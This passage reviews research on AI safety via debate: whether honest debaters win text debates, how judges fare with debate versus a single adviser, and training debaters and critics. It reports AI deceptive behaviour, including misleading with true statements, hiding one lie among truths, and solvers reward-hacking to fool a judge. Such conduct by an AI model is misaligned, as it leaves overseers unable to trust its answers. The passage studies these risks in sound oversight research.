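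The adage still matters because Bob also has to find a false claim first. If a claim takes ten times as much computation to check as to invent, Bob can check ten claims while Alice invents 100. If 30 are false and he picks at random, he finds at least one about 98% of the time. If only one is false, he finds it 10% of the time. In the two-move game, lying is Alice's better strategy whenever Bob exposes the lie less than one time in six, so training would discourage her from making many false claims and encourage her to hide one lie among 99 true statements. If Bob knows the subject, he wouldn't have to pick at random unless the argument is obfuscated.

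The continued-influence effect also occurs in debate, though in a weaker form. A judge who still half believes a refuted claim may not rule against the debater who made it. The debate format does help fill the gap that a correction leaves. Misinformation researchers recommend replacing a false account with another one, and the honest debater has already given a rival answer at the start. In the warehouse fire example, Bob would say that faulty wiring started the fire, as well as that Alice is wrong about the carelessness.

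The result that most challenges the claim that honesty wins is that a model could mislead people using only accurate statements. This persuasion didn't depend on speed or an inattentive audience, and Bob would have no false statement to expose, just as the car dealer who left out the failed engine said nothing false. Costello and colleagues found that their truthful but misleading model moved people less than a lying one did, but they didn't test whether an opponent could have stopped the persuasion altogether.

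## Whether honest debaters win in text debates

Text debates add an opponent, which the persuasion experiments lacked. In 2018, Irving and colleagues left testing them to future work. Researchers then ran debates on physics questions, mainly to find rules that would stop dishonest debaters from being evasive. Later researchers counted how often the honest debater won.

### Accuracy, wins and the effect of skill

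Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer after a debate. It means little unless compared with how often the same judge is right without the debate. The honest win rate is how often the debater arguing for the correct answer wins, and the natural comparison is 50%.

When two equally strong debaters argue for one right answer and one wrong one, the judge's accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate. But the honest debater can win most debates even when debate makes the judge less accurate. For example, if a judge is right 90% of the time alone and the honest debater wins 80% of debates, debate has lowered the judge's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

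Neither figure shows what happens as debaters improve. Suppose honest debaters win 80% of debates between weak models, 70% between better ones and 60% between the best available. They win most debates at each level, but dishonest debaters gain more from skill and might win more than half after further training. The central claim is meant to hold for very strong debaters, so the best test is whether the honest side's advantage grows or shrinks with skill.

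### The usual experiment

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters read the text, but the judge does not. According to *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), this forces the judge to rely on the arguments, which makes the result depend more on reasoning skill. The experimenters assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Either can quote the text, and software marks genuine quotes, which work like the revealed pixels in the image games.

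Experiments on text debates usually compare debate with consultancy, the single-adviser method from the image games. In the text version, the judge can ask questions, and the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed this setup as a worst case of training by human approval, where the raters can't tell true answers from false ones.

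A judge would be right half the time by always believing such an adviser, or by never doing so. An ordinary AI assistant would probably be right more often. Google DeepMind researchers point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, that shows that an opponent protects them from an adviser who may be lying. To learn whether debate is useful at all, we also need to know how well judges do without help.

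### People as debaters

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates between people on questions from the QuALITY dataset, and neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues used longer debates and more experienced debaters. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories, so judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from a story of about 27,700 characters. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

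Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates, compared with 74% of the 96 sessions with a single adviser. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0. Some questions were ambiguous, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge who had read the story would be right only about 92.5% of the time.

The judges also stated a probability for each answer. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

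where p is the probability they gave the correct answer at the end and t is the number of times they extended the session. Someone who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 with an adviser, so by this measure a judge would have done better to guess than to talk to the adviser. Confident mistakes are expensive under this rule. Giving the correct answer a 5% chance costs about 4.3 points.

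Judges believed a lying adviser 40% of the time. In about half of all their mistakes with an adviser, they had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a liar. In a debate, the honest side can supply that evidence without being asked.

In 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence from the story. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the last argument. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled honest debaters to use the evidence better, but they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

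They also tried GPT-4 as the debater and as the adviser. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its advisory sessions. As an adviser, GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

Judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% when people replaced GPT-4 as the debaters, and fell from 80% to 74% when people replaced it as a lone adviser. The proposal needs this pattern, in which more skilled arguers make judges more accurate only when they face an opponent. But neither change was statistically significant, and the experiment compared only two levels of skill.

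### Whether the honest side gains more from skill

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with many more levels of skill. Language models debated the answers to questions about QuALITY stories for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. The judges were other models and 21 people who had passed a selection test.

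| Debaters or adviser | Judge | Accuracy with no help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Close to guessing | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Close to guessing | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

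To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and used another model to choose the most convincing. This second model hadn't read the story, so it picked arguments likely to persuade a judge, whether or not they were true.

They made 20 debaters from four language models in this and similar ways, and held a tournament. They then calculated ratings like those of chess players, one for each debater when it argued for correct answers and one for when it argued for wrong ones. If H is the honest debater's rating and L is the liar's,

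P(honest debater wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((L − H)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means that the honest debater wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means about 76%.

Models had higher ratings when they argued for correct answers, and the gap was larger for more persuasive models. When Khan and colleagues had copies of each model debate each other on new questions, the judge was also more accurate with the more persuasive models. With a single adviser, the same kind of selection for persuasiveness lowered accuracy, and advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. These results are the best evidence from text debates that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

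The honest side may have been ahead because the models were bad at lying. Developers had trained them to be honest, and they often conceded when Khan and colleagues assigned them the wrong answer. But this doesn't easily explain why the lead grew, because selecting persuasive arguments should have helped the side with more room to improve, as it did with advisers.

The growth seems to depend on the quotes. When Khan and colleagues had the debaters argue without them, accuracy fell because liars could more easily invent their own version of the story. When debaters could only quote, accuracy was higher than with quotes and arguments together. In this experiment, much of the honest debater's advantage came from evidence the judge could trust, and free argument helped the liar.

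Model judges did best after one or two rounds. As the debates continued, strong judges stayed about as accurate and weaker ones got worse. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they read a finished debate.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In these debates, the judge needs help because only the debaters can read the story. An expert who knows more physics than the judge has no hidden story to quote as evidence. Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covers nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, and on most of them the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

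Debate beat the single adviser on every set. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat a judge working alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over a judge working alone. The researchers suspect that this is partly because models are trained to answer questions directly, and judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. Judges gave more accurate verdicts when the debaters were stronger, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found.

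The researchers also let the adviser choose its own answer, which is closer to the 2018 rules. Without an opponent, the judge was equally likely to accept the adviser's answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often and wrong answers much less often. In training, a judge who believes every confident answer will reinforce a model's mistakes.

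More recent work suggests that the judge must already be fairly capable for debate to help. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debates about code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain ability level. It did so, for example, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the debater and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

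These results fit the threshold that Irving and colleagues suspected, but using a judge one version behind the debater is a mild test of supervising a more capable system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison by Engels and colleagues in which debate was the most successful of four oversight games for a given gap in skill. All four still succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

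### Judges who start out wrong

The judges of the science-fiction debates had no opinion about the answer beforehand. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose judges so that about half started with a false belief. The debates covered 10 scientific and technological developments. For example, a judge who thought that supersonic aircraft had never existed would read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn and no hidden text.

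Before the debate, 41.3% of people chose the correct statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Among people who talked to a single adviser, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. So debate helped, but the honest debater won far less often than the 88% in the experiment with hidden stories and verified quotes. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related subject that the debate hadn't covered, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

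Confident judges were more reliable than the average judge. Among people who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right, though this figure also includes judges from a group that went on to discuss the question together. Khan and colleagues had found the same pattern, with 94% accuracy among the 65% of verdicts where people were most confident. Developers could therefore discard uncertain verdicts, but that would leave the hardest questions unanswered.

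Model judges who began without an assigned belief were often right before the debate, and debate didn't reliably improve them:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

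The honest debater won 79% of the debates that Claude Sonnet 4 judged, which is lower than the judge's 85% accuracy before the debates. Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false belief, reinforcing what each group already believed. But among copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

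When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 acting as judges discussed a debate afterwards, a copy that was alone in holding the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in holding the wrong view. Carro and colleagues think this could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is indirect because the judges were defending beliefs they had been told to hold, and nobody was trying to win. On panels of different models, the lone judge with the wrong view was more likely to change its view.

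### Debaters trained to win

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments without changing the models that wrote them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models by having them debate copies of themselves. The task was again reading comprehension with assigned sides, and model judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. The researchers found no such relationship for advisers trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

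In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained one debater, Alice, to solve mathematics problems and another, Bob, to criticise the solutions. They measured how often Alice's solutions were correct.

Alice's highest accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. When software that knew the correct answers supplied the rewards, her accuracy reached 77.3%. The gain from debate was small but it lasted, whereas without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak as she learned to fool the judge. Developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so they would probably miss the peak.

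The researchers also tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The match steadily got worse without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. Training with a critic therefore seems to have helped wrong solutions no more than right ones for most of the run. That is better than the adviser's record but weaker than the result from Khan and colleagues, whose honest debaters pulled further ahead.

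They looked for the training cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters alternate between honesty and dishonesty, by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, with no clear sign of cycling. The versions they compared were only 5% of the run apart, so they could have missed a slower cycle.

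Another of their experiments shows that a debater can know the truth and still fail to convince the judge. They gave Bob the correct answers during training and rewarded him for telling right solutions from wrong ones, which he learned to do accurately. When they then rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. If "harder to lie than to refute a lie" means that the judge accepts a correct reply, the claim failed here.

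In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the solver's answers became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. More accurate answers can therefore hide worse judging. Even if the judge often rejects correct solutions, the solver may still do best by being right, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones more often. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy but making the critic more persuasive added little. They selected the best of many attempts instead of training, so their critics may not have faced a solver that had fully learned to exploit the judge.

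### What assigned sides and answerable questions leave out

When experimenters assign sides, every debate contains a lie to refute, but the liar can't choose which lie to defend. Each QuALITY question has three wrong answers, and the experimenters used only the one that readers had marked as the most tempting, which isn't necessarily the easiest to defend. If a liar had an independent 16% chance of winning with each wrong answer and knew in advance which would work, it could win about 41% of the time. The 2018 digit experiment allowed for this by letting the liar try every wrong digit. On an open-ended question, the liar could also invent an answer that nobody had thought to test.

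Debates with assigned sides also depend on the models' willingness to lie. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have ended up arguing for the same position. If the dishonest debater holds back, the honest debater's win rate will be too high.

The hidden text is a convenient way to make the judge ignorant, because everything the judge lacks is in one document that both debaters can read in full, and either can prove what it contains. Khan and colleagues expect debate on other subjects to need a similar source of trustworthy evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They note that a stronger model may know things that it can't cite and that no tool can easily check.

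The questions favour honesty because they have answers that people can find. The experimenters kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. An honest debater could always look up the passage that exposed the lie, so these debates couldn't produce long arguments whose flaws nobody can locate. Even so, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated about one question in ten as completely ambiguous. Judges were told to choose the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, an instruction they couldn't follow for questions with no marked answer.

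The results also don't show why honest debaters lost. If they lost 16% of debates because of careless mistakes, stronger debaters should lose fewer. If they lost because 16% of the questions had a lie that works on this judge, a debater trained to win would learn to tell it. Experimenters could begin to separate these explanations by having different debaters argue the same questions many times. Michael and colleagues warn that a strong dishonest strategy may exist that their debaters never discovered or gave up on too early. They think finding out requires training debaters much harder to win, which may be practical only with AI systems.

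The Google DeepMind mathematics experiment comes closest to this, because Alice could have learned to write convincing wrong solutions but mostly learned to solve the problems. However, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems without help, and Alice never got above 75%, so she knew better than the judge on only a small range of problems.
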